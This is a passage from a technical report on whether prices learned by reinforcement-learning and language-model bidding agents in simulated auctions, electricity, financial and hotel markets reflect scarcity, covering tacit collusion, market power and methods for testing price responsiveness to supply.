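Total payments don't always fall when bidders coordinate. In a simulation based on prices from real advertising auctions, a group of four paid 0.660 per auction when it didn't coordinate and 0.773 when it did. But it also won far more when it coordinated, and its payment per unit of value dropped from about 1.06 to 0.83. In all these simulations, the outside bids came from a fixed distribution, so outsiders couldn't adapt or form a group of their own.

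Agents with individual rewards can also come to act as a team even if their designer doesn't change those rewards. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) considers a repeated second-price auction in which the users who own the agents can pay one another. The user with the highest value promises the other agents a tiny payment for bidding zero. Because these agents can't profitably outbid that user's truthful bid, they learn to bid zero for the payment, and the price falls to zero.

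Platforms often respond with a minimum price. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment where 48 advertising agents bid at the same time, and it sets a floor price to stop them from colluding on low bids. A floor protects revenue, but the price still doesn't reflect scarcity. If the four buyers shared a reward and the floor were 3, the price would be 3 whether one, two, three or four units were on sale, although with four units, one would go unsold.

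## Profit-seeking agents whose prices still mislead

Rewarding each agent with its own profit removes the main incentive that a shared reward creates to keep prices low, and it makes overbidding expensive. But these agents can still learn prices far from the competitive level, because the bids they settle on also depend on how they learn and how much competition they face.

### An auction that settles at a quarter of the value

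Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, studied a simple auction in which two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. Each chooses among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The winner earns 1 minus the price, the loser earns nothing, and ties are equally likely to go either way.

Competition should push the price close to 1. If both agents bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. An agent that raised its bid to 0.35 would win every time and earn 0.65. Outbidding the other agent is profitable at almost every shared bid, so the competitive outcome is for both to bid 0.95. The competitive bid is also 0.95 in a second-price auction, where bidding higher never reduces an agent's profit as long as all bids are below 1.

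Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. In second-price auctions, the agents learned to bid 0.95. In first-price auctions, the average price was 0.24, so each agent earned about 0.38 per auction, compared with 0.025 at a price of 0.95.

The losing agent also values the item at 1, so a second item would be worth about four times the learned first-price figure.

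### Low bids without punishment

Banchio and Skrzypacz call this outcome tacit collusion, meaning that prices stay away from the competitive level without any agreement or communication. The term covers several causes. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* reports that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguished genuine from spurious collusion in 2023. In genuine collusion, agents learn to punish competition. For example, two agents might both bid 0.20 because each has learned that its rival will respond to a higher bid by bidding 0.95 for a while. In spurious collusion, an agent would gain by bidding more but has explored too little to find out.

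The agents in the first-price experiment fit neither description neatly. They could not punish a rival deliberately, because their only record of the past was a running estimate of what each of the 19 bids was worth. Their low bids also didn't depend on exploration ending. In a run of 100 million auctions, Banchio and Skrzypacz had the agents keep trying a random bid about once in every thousand auctions, and the bids kept moving but stayed low most of the time.

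Banchio and Skrzypacz explain this as a cycle. Suppose both agents bid 0.30 until one discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other then loses every auction, so its estimate of the payoff from bidding 0.30 falls, and it tries other bids until it also bids 0.35. Each agent now wins half the time and earns 0.325 on average, less than the 0.35 it averaged when both bid 0.30. As their estimates for 0.35 fall, both agents move back towards 0.30, and if they do so at about the same time, the low price returns.

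A second-price auction doesn't pull bids down in this way, because winning by a smaller margin doesn't save the winner anything. Further simulations support this explanation. When both agents started at 0.40, second-price bids climbed back to the top and first-price bids stayed low. Limiting agents to experimenting with neighbouring bids changed little. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial tendency to try lower bids, prices fell below the competitive level in second-price auctions too.

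Banchio and Skrzypacz nearly eliminated the problem by telling the agents the lowest bid that would have won each auction. Each agent could then work out what all 19 bids would have earned and update every estimate at once. After both agents have moved to 0.35, each can calculate that 0.30 would have lost, so neither has a reason to return to it. With this information, first-price bids settled around 0.90. Google began giving it to buyers in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to the first-price format. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could help agents with better memories monitor and punish one another.

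### How much depends on the learner

The average price of 0.24 depends heavily on how the agents are designed. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids and then altered the agents. In the original design, every bid starts with an estimated value of 100, which is what an agent would earn by winning all future auctions for free. When Bichler and colleagues started the estimates at zero and kept exploration constant, bids rose to the competitive level. Bids also came much closer to that level when the agents gave future rewards far less weight. A Q-learning agent also learned to bid competitively against a rival using Exp3, a method that gradually shifts probability towards bids that have earned high rewards.

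Bichler and colleagues suggest that high starting values make low bids more stable, and the update rule makes this plausible. When every estimate is 100, a bid's estimate falls by 0.01 if it wins at 0.20, by 0.04 if it wins at 0.80, and by 0.05 if it loses. An agent usually repeats the bid with the highest estimate, so early in training it keeps returning to low bids that have won.

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* varied ten features of the auction and the agents across 1,024 runs. Q-learning agents that valued the item at 1 paid an average of 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference well within chance. For conditions close to the original ones (two far-sighted agents that update one estimate at a time), the largest effects in the paper's statistical model put first-price revenue only about 0.02 below second-price revenue, compared with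 the original gap of 0.71. Exploration may explain the smaller gap, because these agents began by bidding entirely at random and cut back slowly, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents experimented in at most 2.5% of auctions.

In the same paper, the effect of the auction format depended on the kind of agent. First-price revenue was 19% lower than second-price revenue with one learning method and 9% lower with another. It was 9% and 29% higher with two kinds of pacing agent, which adjust their bids to spread a budget over time. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that learned first-price bids are too low.

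A low price can also be the competitive outcome if an agent's reward measures profit in an unusual way. Advertisers often judge bidding services by return on investment, which is profit divided by spending. Bichler and colleagues worked out what bidders with this goal should do in a first-price auction with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a minimum price of 0.05. Their formulas give these bids for a buyer with a value of 1:

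| Number of bidders | Bid that maximises profit | Bid that maximises return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With two bidders, changing the goal halves the bid without collusion or a failure to learn. If the reward is value divided by spending, with nothing subtracted, winning never gives a negative reward, however high the price. Bichler and colleagues show that everyone bidding the maximum is then an equilibrium unless a budget prevents it, so bids can saturate even when the reward includes the payment.

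The return-on-investment bids are too low at every level of competition, but they rise faster than the profit-maximising bids when a bidder joins. Their level would mislead an observer about the value of another unit, though they might still be useful for telling whether demand had increased.

### What happens when more bidders arrive

*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* compares single-item auctions with two and four bidders. When every bidder valued the item at 1, doubling the number of bidders raised the price by about 0.17. A second item would have been worth 1 in either case, so the increase reflected competition between bidders, as in the processor market with identical jobs.

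Experiments with varying values are a better test. Each bidder received a private signal between 0 and 1, and its value depended on that signal and, in some runs, partly on the other bidders' signals. The highest losing value tends to rise with the number of bidders, so the price should rise too. The learned prices below combine the paper's average revenues with its estimated effect of adding bidders. The benchmark is calculated for competitive bidders whose signals are spread evenly.

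| Bidders | Average price, two bidders | Average price, four bidders | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Q-learning | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| LinUCB | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

LinUCB favours bids whose payoffs are still uncertain, while Thompson sampling draws random payoff estimates from its current probability distribution and chooses the bid that looks best under them. The comparison is rough for both methods because half of their runs had a minimum price of 0.3, which slightly raises the two-bidder benchmark.

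Q-learning and LinUCB produced the same average price, 0.46, across all their runs. But when bidders joined, the Q-learning price rose only half as much as it should have, while the LinUCB price rose slightly too much. The Q-learning price was therefore too high when the item was less scarce and too low when it was more scarce, an error that comparing only the average with a benchmark would not have revealed.

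### Electricity offers above cost

Researchers can study the level and responsiveness of prices more closely in electricity markets, because demand changes from hour to hour and the simulated generators' costs are known. In the basic design, generators offer power at prices they choose, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has met demand. The last accepted offer sets the price for everyone, although congested lines can make prices differ between places.

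*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five electricity markets in which each agent's reward is its own profit. Its main day-ahead market uses a simplified British grid with 66 generators and a year of real demand. Each generator offers power at its cost multiplied by a markup between 1 and 2. Pan and colleagues trained four versions of the agents, and the average markup ended near 1.5 in all four.

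On 36 days that the agents had not trained on, prices under two versions averaged 1.50 and 1.56 times what they would have been with offers at cost, and they were above the at-cost level on every day. Total production costs changed by less than 1%, so the market still ran roughly the right power stations, but customers paid about 50% more.

The learned prices look more like the result of ordinary market power than of successful coordination. The generators' combined profit would have been higher if all 66 had raised their markups to 2 together, so the agents had not learned to act as a cartel. Pan and colleagues then raised one generator's markup while holding the others fixed, and total profit never exceeded the level the agents had already reached. They conclude that a generator had nothing to gain from raising its offer further on its own.

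However, 1.5 is also the middle of the permitted range, and untrained agents start near the middle. On an American test grid that capped markups at 1.4, the average markups were 1.19 and 1.21, again almost exactly in the middle of the range. Prices there were only 1.10 and 1.07 times the cost-based level. Pan and colleagues explain that the generators setting the price learned to offer power closer to cost, since a generator lost sales if it was the only one to keep its offer high. A low-cost generator that almost never sets the price has little reason to change its offer, so the average markup can stay high while the price falls.

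This is even clearer in the real-time market, which corrects differences between the day-ahead schedule and actual demand. Of the 66 generators, 36 never ran, so their offers had no effect on their profits. When each generator had its own neural network, training barely changed the average markup of these idle generators, from 1.48 to 1.49 in one version. When all the generators shared a network, it fell from 1.52 to 1.03, because training that network on the active generators changed the idle generators' offers too. In both cases, the idle generators' offers gave no information about their costs or about supply.

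High profits can be just as misleading. In a market for reserve capacity, untrained agents making random reserve offers earned £2 million to £4.5 million a day more than they would have with truthful offers. After training, one version earned only £0.56 million a day more than with truthful offers, and no version did better than it had before training. Training had reduced an advantage the agents started with, but an observer who saw only the final profits might have concluded that they had learned to collude.

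### Whether a marked-up price still rises in a shortage

If every generator multiplies its cost by the same markup $k$, the order of the offers doesn't change. Leaving aside congested lines, the price at demand $D$ is

$$P(D) = k \times C(D),$$

where $C(D)$ is the cost of the last generator needed. The price is too high, but it rises by the same percentage as that cost.

Suppose four power stations can each supply 10 gigawatts, at costs of £20, £30, £50 and £90 per megawatt-hour. The table compares the cost of the last station needed with three possible learned prices.

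| Demand (gigawatts) | Cost of last station needed | Price, constant markup of 1.5 | Price, markup growing from 1.1 to 2 | Price, every offer at a cap of £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £20 | £30 | £22 | £100 |
| 15 | £30 | £45 | £36 | £100 |
| 25 | £50 | £75 | £75 | £100 |
| 35 | £90 | £135 | £180 | £100 |

If sellers always charge 1.5 times their cost, a factory deciding when to run an energy-hungry process can still see when power is scarcest. But an investor could wrongly decide to build a station that produces at £60, because the market price is £75 even though the power it would replace costs only £50. An investor who knew the markup could divide the price by 1.5 to find the cost.

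A markup that grows in shortages, as in the electricity auctions that Holmberg and Newbery surveyed, is harder to correct. When every offer is at the price cap, the level of scarcity can't be recovered from the offers.

The British simulation is probably closest to the constant-markup case, at least when the generators shared a PPO network. Those generators all learned almost the same markup, which raised the whole range of offers at the busiest hours of a low-demand, a medium-demand and a high-demand day and left the demand line where it was. Demand varied from 17.2 to 47.4 gigawatts over the year, so prices should still have risen as more expensive stations had to run. This is inferred from the offers, though, and an average price ratio over 36 days doesn't show whether markups grew in tight hours. The agents could see a demand forecast before making their offers, so they had the information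 to raise markups when supply was short.

A price can also vary less because scarcity itself has changed. In another of the five markets, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade electricity with one another. Pan and colleagues had some of them charge at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and discharge in the evening. One household gained about €1.13 a day by doing this, but the gain disappeared once around 210 to 240 households did the same. Their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price. The smaller price difference correctly reflected a smaller midday surplus and a smaller evening shortage.

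The opposite happened in a market where a local network operator pays battery owners to relieve overloaded lines. The agents kept their prices near the minimum, because a small increase sent the work to cheaper rivals. Instead, they planned more charging, which put more load on the line, so the operator had to buy relief more often. With 24 learning agents, the share of periods in which it bought relief rose from 5.0% to 18.7%. When Pan and colleagues excluded this extra charging from the operator's calculation, most of the effect disappeared.

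The sellers had created a real need for relief in those periods, so even a price that tracked that need perfectly could have led the operator to enlarge a line unnecessarily.

### Prices that reveal what an asset is worth

Researchers also study whether learned prices in financial markets carry information, though about an asset's value rather than its scarcity. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period, while other traders buy and sell at random (noise trading). Q-learning agents replace the informed traders, and each agent's reward is its own trading profit.

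A market maker sees the total orders $y$ without knowing who placed them. It sets the price at

$$p = \bar{v} + \lambda y,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the asset's average value and $\lambda$ is how much the price moves for each unit ordered. When the asset is worth more than average, informed traders want to buy, but their buying raises the price and reveals what they know. If the true value is $v$ and two informed traders compete, each should order $(v - \bar{v})/3\lambda$. A perfect cartel would have each order only $(v - \bar{v})/4\lambda$. Putting these orders into the price formula shows that, on average, competition moves the price two thirds of the way from $\bar{v}$ to $v$, while a cartel moves it half of the way.

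Price informativeness is how much one can learn about the asset's value from its price. A simple measure of it in this model is a signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the informed traders' combined orders divided by the variance of the random orders. For a given $\lambda$, the cartel's orders are three quarters the size of the competitive ones, so the ratio falls to 9/16, or about 56%, of its competitive level.

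How much this matters depends on the noise. In the paper's main settings, $\lambda$ is about 0.002 and the random orders have a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 100. At the higher level, the asset's value accounts for about 91% of the variation in price under competition and 85% under a perfect cartel. At the lower level, it accounts for nearly all of the variation in both cases, so an observer who knew that the traders were colluding could recover the asset's value by doubling the price's movement away from $\bar{v}$. An observer who assumed competition would consistently underestimate how far the value had moved. As with a constant markup in electricity, the price would still contain most of the information, but people would need to know how to interpret it.

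Dou and colleagues found that the agents often colluded to earn more than the competitive profit, which made prices less informative and increased mispricing. The collusion arose in two ways. The first appeared when there was little noise and many other investors whose demand depended only on the price. In these conditions, the agents learned to use price triggers. Each agent could observe the previous period's price and asset value. An unusually large price move suggested that somebody had traded too aggressively, and the agents responded by trading aggressively themselves, which reduced everyone's profit. This kind of punishment can sustain collusion only when prices are clear enough to show that somebody has deviated.

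With more noise, or with few of these other investors, the agents failed to learn that larger orders would be more profitable. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than average, the noise is at its higher level, and the other informed agent orders the cartel amount of 125. Ordering 125 as well earns 62.5 on average, while ordering 167 earns about 69. But a typical random order raises or lowers the profit by about 33 on the larger order and by 25 on the smaller one.

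Bad luck has a more lasting effect on an agent's learning than good luck. An agent that loses money on a large order by chance lowers its estimate of the profit from orders of that size and stops placing them, so it rarely discovers that it was unlucky. If it makes an unusually large profit by chance, it keeps placing such orders until the estimate returns to a realistic level. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, because the agents discard aggressive strategies too early. The resulting caution resembles an agreement to trade less, but no agent is punishing another.

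Reducing noise strengthens collusion through price triggers, because agents can detect deviations more easily, but weakens collusion through over-pruning, because large orders become less risky to try. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarises the simulations as showing collusion at low and high noise but not in between.

The experiment's limited choice of order sizes could have made collusion too easy to find, but it can't fully explain the collusion, because agents came close to competing at intermediate levels of noise. They chose among 15 sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel amount to slightly above the competitive one. Only two of the 15 were larger than the competitive amount, so agents choosing at random would also have traded too cautiously on average.

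Goldstein also describes later simulations with agents that can plan ahead. When the asset's value rises, these agents buy enough to push the price well above the new value, then sell as the price falls back, profiting at the expense of traders who follow price trends. The price then moves too much instead of too little. Multiplying by a fixed factor can't correct the error, because its size changes from one period to the next.

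## How to test whether a learned price reports scarcity

Changing the supply and watching the price is a better test than measuring revenue, total value or job completion time. Those measures can miss a learned price that is much too high but still rises in a shortage, or one that has a sensible average but hardly responds to supply.

### Good scores with uninformative prices

A common score for hotels is revenue per available room, the share of rooms sold multiplied by the average price paid. A hotel that sells 80% of its rooms at 100 scores 80, and so does one that sells 50% at 160. Rawat describes a field trial at a Chinese budget chain in which a learning agent set the average discount. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8% on average across five hotels, but some hotels gained by filling more rooms and others by charging more.

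A price can bring in nearly all the possible revenue without being informative about scarcity. *Revenue Gaps for Static and Dynamic Posted Pricing of Homogeneous Goods* (Dütting, Fischer and Klimm, 2016) compares a seller who adjusts the price to the number of units and buyers left with one who keeps a single price, which reveals nothing about how many units are left. With $k$ units and many buyers, the fixed price loses at most a fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2\pi k}$ of the best possible revenue, or 4% for 100 units. This holds for a seller without rivals and for many common distributions of buyers' values. If a few buyers value the good far more than the rest, a fixed price can lose up to half of the best possible revenue.

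Total welfare is also a poor test. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts a 1993 experiment in which Gode and Sunder replaced human traders with programs that bid at random but never accepted a loss. The programs captured almost as much of the possible gain from trade as people did, mainly because of the market's rules. Gode and Sunder recommended a different measure for judging traders, according to *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019). They also kept supply and demand fixed within each experiment, so they didn't test whether prices would respond to a change in either.

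Faster job completion can mislead too. In the processor market, urgent jobs finished sooner under the reward whose price ignored the number of cores.

### A hotel that filled up at the lowest price

*Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) simulates two 100-room hotels that have 30 days to sell rooms for a future date. Every day each hotel chooses one of seven prices from 100 to 220, and each potential guest books one of the hotels or neither. Hotel B follows a fixed rule that raises its price as its rooms run low, as the date approaches and as the market strengthens. Hotel A is a learning agent whose reward is its own revenue per available room. It can't see Hotel B's rule or how many rooms Hotel B has left.

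In an early run, Hotel A learned to charge 100 every time, whether it had 90 rooms left or two. It filled 98% of its rooms and earned 98.3 per available room. In the study's final run, Hotel B filled only 77% of its rooms but earned about 108 per available room, at an average price of about 141. Hotel A's revenue per available room was roughly 9% lower, but an owner without Hotel B for comparison might have taken a nearly full hotel for a success.

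The failed repairs make a stronger case against relying on revenue, because most of them brought it close to Hotel B's or above it.

| Change to Hotel A's agent | Revenue per available room | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|
| More random exploration | About 104 | Filled 95% of rooms at an average price of about 109 |
| Learning from five days of rewards at a time | Near Hotel B's in a pilot | Prices close to a fixed mixture, whatever the state of the hotel |
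| Penalty for undercutting Hotel B | 107.7, against 107.1 for Hotel B | Distorted use of the rarer prices |
| Forecast of Hotel B's price as an extra input | 0.5 above Hotel B | Still sold more rooms at lower prices |
| Copying Hotel B's most likely price, with no reward | 1.8 above Hotel B | Overused the most common prices |

Copying failed because what Hotel A could see was often compatible with several Hotel B prices. In their follow-up, *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails* (2026), Zhu and Chang trained a program to predict Hotel B's price. It was right 77% of the time using only what Hotel A could see, and 95% when it also knew how many rooms Hotel B had left. A copier that always picks the likeliest price never uses the others. When Zhu and Chang made the copier draw prices at random from its predicted probabilities, it matched fewer individual prices (70% instead of 78%)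 but came closer to Hotel B's overall mix.

Their successful repair builds on this. Hotel A first learns a distribution $\pi_M$ of Hotel B's likely prices, based on Hotel A's own situation and Hotel B's last three prices. It then trains a pricing policy $\pi$ with the daily reward

$$r = \frac{\text{price} \times \text{rooms sold}}{100} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_M).$$

The last term measures how far the policy's price probabilities differ from the learned ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In the final run, with $\beta = 30$, Hotel A earned 108.2 and Hotel B earned 108.1. Hotel A filled 77.1% of its rooms and Hotel B filled 76.8%. Both hotels charged 120 on 43% of days.

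A separate comparison shows how much the penalty's strength matters. In the table, each gap is Hotel A's figure minus Hotel B's. The last column is the share of Hotel A's prices that would have to change for its overall price distribution to match Hotel B's.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Revenue gap | Occupancy gap | Average price gap | Prices out of place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 | −3.0 points | +1.19 | 5.8% |
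| 1 | −0.9 | −0.6 points | +0.09 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 0.0 | +0.2 points | −0.39 | 1.0% |

Without the penalty, this agent charged slightly more than Hotel B and filled fewer rooms, the opposite of the early collapse to 100. So the same revenue reward can produce different faults under different learning methods. The right value of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, so a designer would have to retune it for another market.

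Copying accounts for most of the result. In the follow-up, an agent with no revenue reward drew its prices from the learned distribution. It earned 107.9 and did about as well on the other measures.

### Whose scarcity the hotel's price follows

Matching a competitor's overall price distribution doesn't show that an agent raises prices as rooms run out. An agent that ignored how many rooms it had left could match Hotel B's distribution exactly by charging 120 on a random 43% of days, 140 on another 23%, and so on.

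Zhu and Chang's follow-up partly closes this gap. It compares prices in four cases, based on whether it was early or late in the selling period and whether Hotel A had many or few rooms left. The prices set by the agent with the penalty stayed close to Hotel B's in all four. A second agent, which learned from the first and didn't see Hotel B's prices, did worse early in the period when few rooms were left, with about 3% of its prices out of place compared with 1% overall.

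But every comparison is still with Hotel B's price, which depends on how many rooms Hotel B has left. Suppose Hotel A is almost full because it has been undercutting Hotel B, which still has plenty of space. Hotel B's rule gives a low price, so an agent at Hotel A that has learned to charge what Hotel B would charge will also set a low price, even though Hotel A is running out of rooms.

One of the follow-up's experiments comes close to testing this. Zhu and Chang gave Hotel A 120 rooms instead of 100 and left Hotel B unchanged. *On Policies for Single-leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* (2018) restates a 1994 theorem by Gallego and van Ryzin that, at any given moment, a seller with more stock should charge strictly less. Yet Hotel A's guests paid an average of 141.0, up from 140.3 with 100 rooms. The theorem covers a single seller, and any fall should have been small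 because Hotel A already left about 23 of its 100 rooms empty on average. Still, there is no sign here that the price followed Hotel A's own supply.

Hotel B's rule may also be wrong. Zhu and Chang tuned it by hand, and they acknowledge that their method will preserve the faults of a biased or collusive competitor.

### Changing supply and nothing else

In the supply test, the experimenter changes the number of units on sale and records the price. The experimenter holds the buyers' values fixed because higher values would also raise the price.

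The tester could save a simulated processor market at some moment, including its agents and waiting jobs, then make two copies and remove two of the four cores from one of them. If both copies use the same random numbers, the same jobs arrive in each, and any lasting difference in price comes from the missing cores.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, used this kind of comparison to test whether pricing agents would punish a rival for undercutting them. They cloned a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the clone, and compared its rival's next moves with those in the original market. Profits alone could not have revealed the punishment, because two kinds of trained agent earned the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves, but only one kind responded to a price cut.

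Tran and Yu also tested the method itself, and a supply test needs the same checks. First, two unchanged copies should behave alike. When Tran and Yu ran language models on their own system, 94–98% of the responses in unchanged copies agreed, but only 23–45% agreed when they used OpenAI's online service. With that much noise, a small price difference in a single pair of copies is weak evidence that the agents responded to supply. Second, the test should detect a response in agents known to respond, and none in agents that can't. In a market where winners pay their own bids, a program that always bids 5 would be an example of an agent that can't respond.

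A tester can freeze the agents' policies and then change supply, which shows whether the price would move on the day some cores failed. Training new agents at each level of supply shows where the price would settle later. The experiments on Fruit Market and on two and four cores used only the second method.

*When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) gives an example of a test with frozen policies, although it changed costs instead of supply. Two Q-learning sellers trained in a market where production costs fell at unpredictable times. Tadigotla then froze their policies and cut the cost from 1.00 to 0.70. In the condition with the fastest information and price changes, their prices fell by 56% and 44% of the cut. These sellers could see the current cost and had experienced such cuts during training. If bidders never experienced a shortage in training, a price that fails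 to move during a test shortage may show only that they lack experience.

The supply test can also mislead when the price moves, because the cause may be market power or rivalry rather than scarcity, as it may have been in the processor market with identical jobs. Such errors are easier to spot when the jobs differ in value and the test includes a level of supply that exceeds demand.

### How far the price should move

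Several measures can help interpret the results. The next table applies them to the four example markets from the start of this report, which sell one to four units to buyers who value a unit at 8, 6, 4 and 2. The slope is the change in price per extra unit, from a straight line fitted to all four prices. The information column assumes that all four supply levels are equally likely.

| What the price reports | Price with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units | Slope | Average distance from shadow price | Information about supply | Bids at the cap |
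|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | 6, 4, 2, 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 bits | None |
| Value | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 bits | None |
| Market power | 8, 6, 6, 6 | −0.6 | 3.5 | 0.81 bits | No bids |
| Next to nothing | 10, 10, 10, 0 | −3 | 4.5 | 0.81 bits | All |

The market whose bids are stuck at the cap has the steepest overall slope because its price collapses once there is a unit for everyone, but its slope is zero between one unit and three. A single slope can therefore hide the part of the range that matters most, and testing only two levels of supply can't show how the slope changes. Tadigotla makes a similar point about costs, noting that one size of cut doesn't identify a general rate of response.

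A slope also can't show whether the level of the price is right, so the tester needs a computed shadow price. *Dynamic Run-Out Pricing for Perishable Goods* (Ekbatani, 2026) provides a way to calculate one for a hotel that offers premium rooms to guests one by one. Let $V(k,n)$ be the most revenue the hotel can expect with $k$ rooms left and $n$ guests still to come. If the next guest buys at price $p$, the hotel receives $p$ and can expect $V(k-1,n-1)$ from the remaining guests. Otherwise, it can expect $V(k,n-1)$. Working backwards from the last guest gives the best price for each $k$ and $n$.

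When guests' willingness to pay follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and there are many guests, Ekbatani shows that

$$V(k,n) \approx k \ln n - k - \ln k!.$$

Subtracting $V(k-1,n)$ gives the revenue the hotel would lose with one room fewer, which is about $\ln(n/k) - 1$. Ekbatani recommends a price of $\ln(n/k)$. With 200 guests and four rooms, the price is 3.9 and the room is worth 2.9 to the hotel. With eight rooms, the figures are 3.2 and 2.2. The price responds correctly to supply, but it is always about 1 higher than the room's value to the hotel because the hotel has market power. A manager who could create a ninth room for 2.5 might do so after seeing the price of 3.2, although the room would add only about 2.1 in revenue.

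Revenue is again a weak test of whether a price reflects scarcity. By the same formulas, the hotel with eight rooms would still earn about 93% as much if it charged every guest 3.2, however many rooms it had left.

A shadow price measures scarcity accurately only if the costs or values used to calculate it are accurate. Electricity markets already calculate shadow prices to decide what to pay, and Pan and colleagues checked their shadow prices against an independent program. But the calculation uses the generators' offers, which may differ from their costs. If every offer is 1.5 times the cost, the program will solve the problem correctly but with the wrong costs. The tester has to repeat the calculation with true costs or values, which are available in a simulation but usually not in a live market.

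There may also be more than one correct price. *Integrating Learning and Optimization for Open Transport Capacity Pooling under Disruption* (2026) describes a market for transport capacity in which extra capacity costs more beyond a certain amount. At exactly that amount, a range of shadow prices can be valid, much as a range of prices can clear the market when one unit is on sale to the four buyers. A fair test therefore accepts any price in that range.

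### Measuring information in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For supply $S$ and price $P$, it is

$$I(S;P) = \sum_{s,p} \Pr(s,p)\,\log_2 \frac{\Pr(s,p)}{\Pr(s)\Pr(p)}.$$

Suppose a machine has two working cores on half of all days and four on the rest. If the price is always 5, it carries 0 bits of information about the number of cores. If the price is 5 with two cores and 3 with four, it carries 1 bit, which is enough to identify the number of cores. If those two prices are swapped on a tenth of the days with each core count, the price carries about 0.53 bits.

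The maximum mutual information between price and supply depends on how uncertain supply is. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy (average uncertainty) of either quantity, as *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) notes when discussing messages between agents. Two equally likely supply levels have an entropy of 1 bit. If the machine has only two cores on one day in ten, even a price that reveals supply perfectly carries only 0.47 bits.

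The measure ignores direction. Prices of 3 with two cores and 5 with four would also carry 1 bit, although they would lead buyers to use more cores when fewer were available. Something like this happens in Ye (2025), *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, which simulated two Q-learning sellers that could see whether demand was high or low before setting their prices. Sellers that gave future profit a lot of weight mostly charged the same price in both states, which would carry 0 bits. Those that gave it less weight set prices that were informative but moved in the wrong direction. They tended to charge less when demand was high, because high demand increased the immediate gain from undercutting.

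Mutual information also ignores the size of price differences, so prices of 5.00 and 4.99 can carry as much of it as prices of 5 and 3. It is easy to overestimate, too. If a tester records 20 different prices, ten in each supply state, the formula gives 1 bit even when the prices are pure noise. Shuffling the supply labels and recalculating shows how much of the result could be due to chance. Combining data from different conditions can lead to an underestimate. If a shortage raises the price by day and lowers it equally by night, the combined data may show no mutual information even though the price responds in both periods.

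How much an observer learns from a price also depends on what they already know, as *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) explains for financial markets. An operator who can count the working cores learns nothing about their number from the price, but a customer who can't count them may learn a lot.

Finally, an informative price may not affect what anyone does. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents that could send each other messages while playing simple games. The messages carried information about what the sender would do next but did not influence the other agent. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing a message directly to see whether the receiver acts differently. In a processor market, the tester could show the agents a higher price and check whether the less valuable jobs wait.

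### Bids at the cap

The share of bids at the highest permitted level is easy to compute and can reveal a price that has no room to rise. With two cores and the commercial reward, the processor market's price was already at the maximum of 5, so it could not have risen if another core had failed. The minimum matters too, since Hotel A set every price at the lowest permitted level and the refineries with a shared reward bid zero for permits.

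A bid at the cap can be truthful, as in that experiment, where the cap equalled the value of every job. Raising the cap to 10 and retraining the agents would separate truthful bids from saturated ones, because truthful bids would stay at 5. A count of bids at the cap can also miss bids that gather below it, such as those that always equal the job's priority. Losing bids are best counted separately, since one of them may set the price.

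### Repeating the test

Learned prices can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that undercut it, then paired the model with a copy of itself. A 10% price cut led to a loss for the agent that made it in only four of nine seeds, so a single run could have suggested either that such a cut leads to a loss or that it doesn't. Tadigotla used 60 seeds for each of 16 conditions, kept all 960 runs, and treated each seed as one observation, although the simulations produced 1.92 million time steps.

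An average over seeds can still be misleading. If the price responds fully to a shortage in half the runs and not at all in the other half, the average response is 50%, even though no run had a 50% response.

The test also needs to vary the learning algorithm. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a Q-learning agent and found no sustained collusion in ten runs, whether or not the Q-learning agent kept learning. The language model tried to establish cooperative prices, but the Q-learning agent did not respond. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. A supply test that only Q-learning agents have passed is therefore weak evidence about other bidders.

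Repeating the training with different seeds or algorithms can't reveal a fault that all the runs share. If the reward leaves out the payment, bids may reach the cap in every run, and the prices will agree closely across runs without reflecting scarcity.

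## Charging agents for their bids

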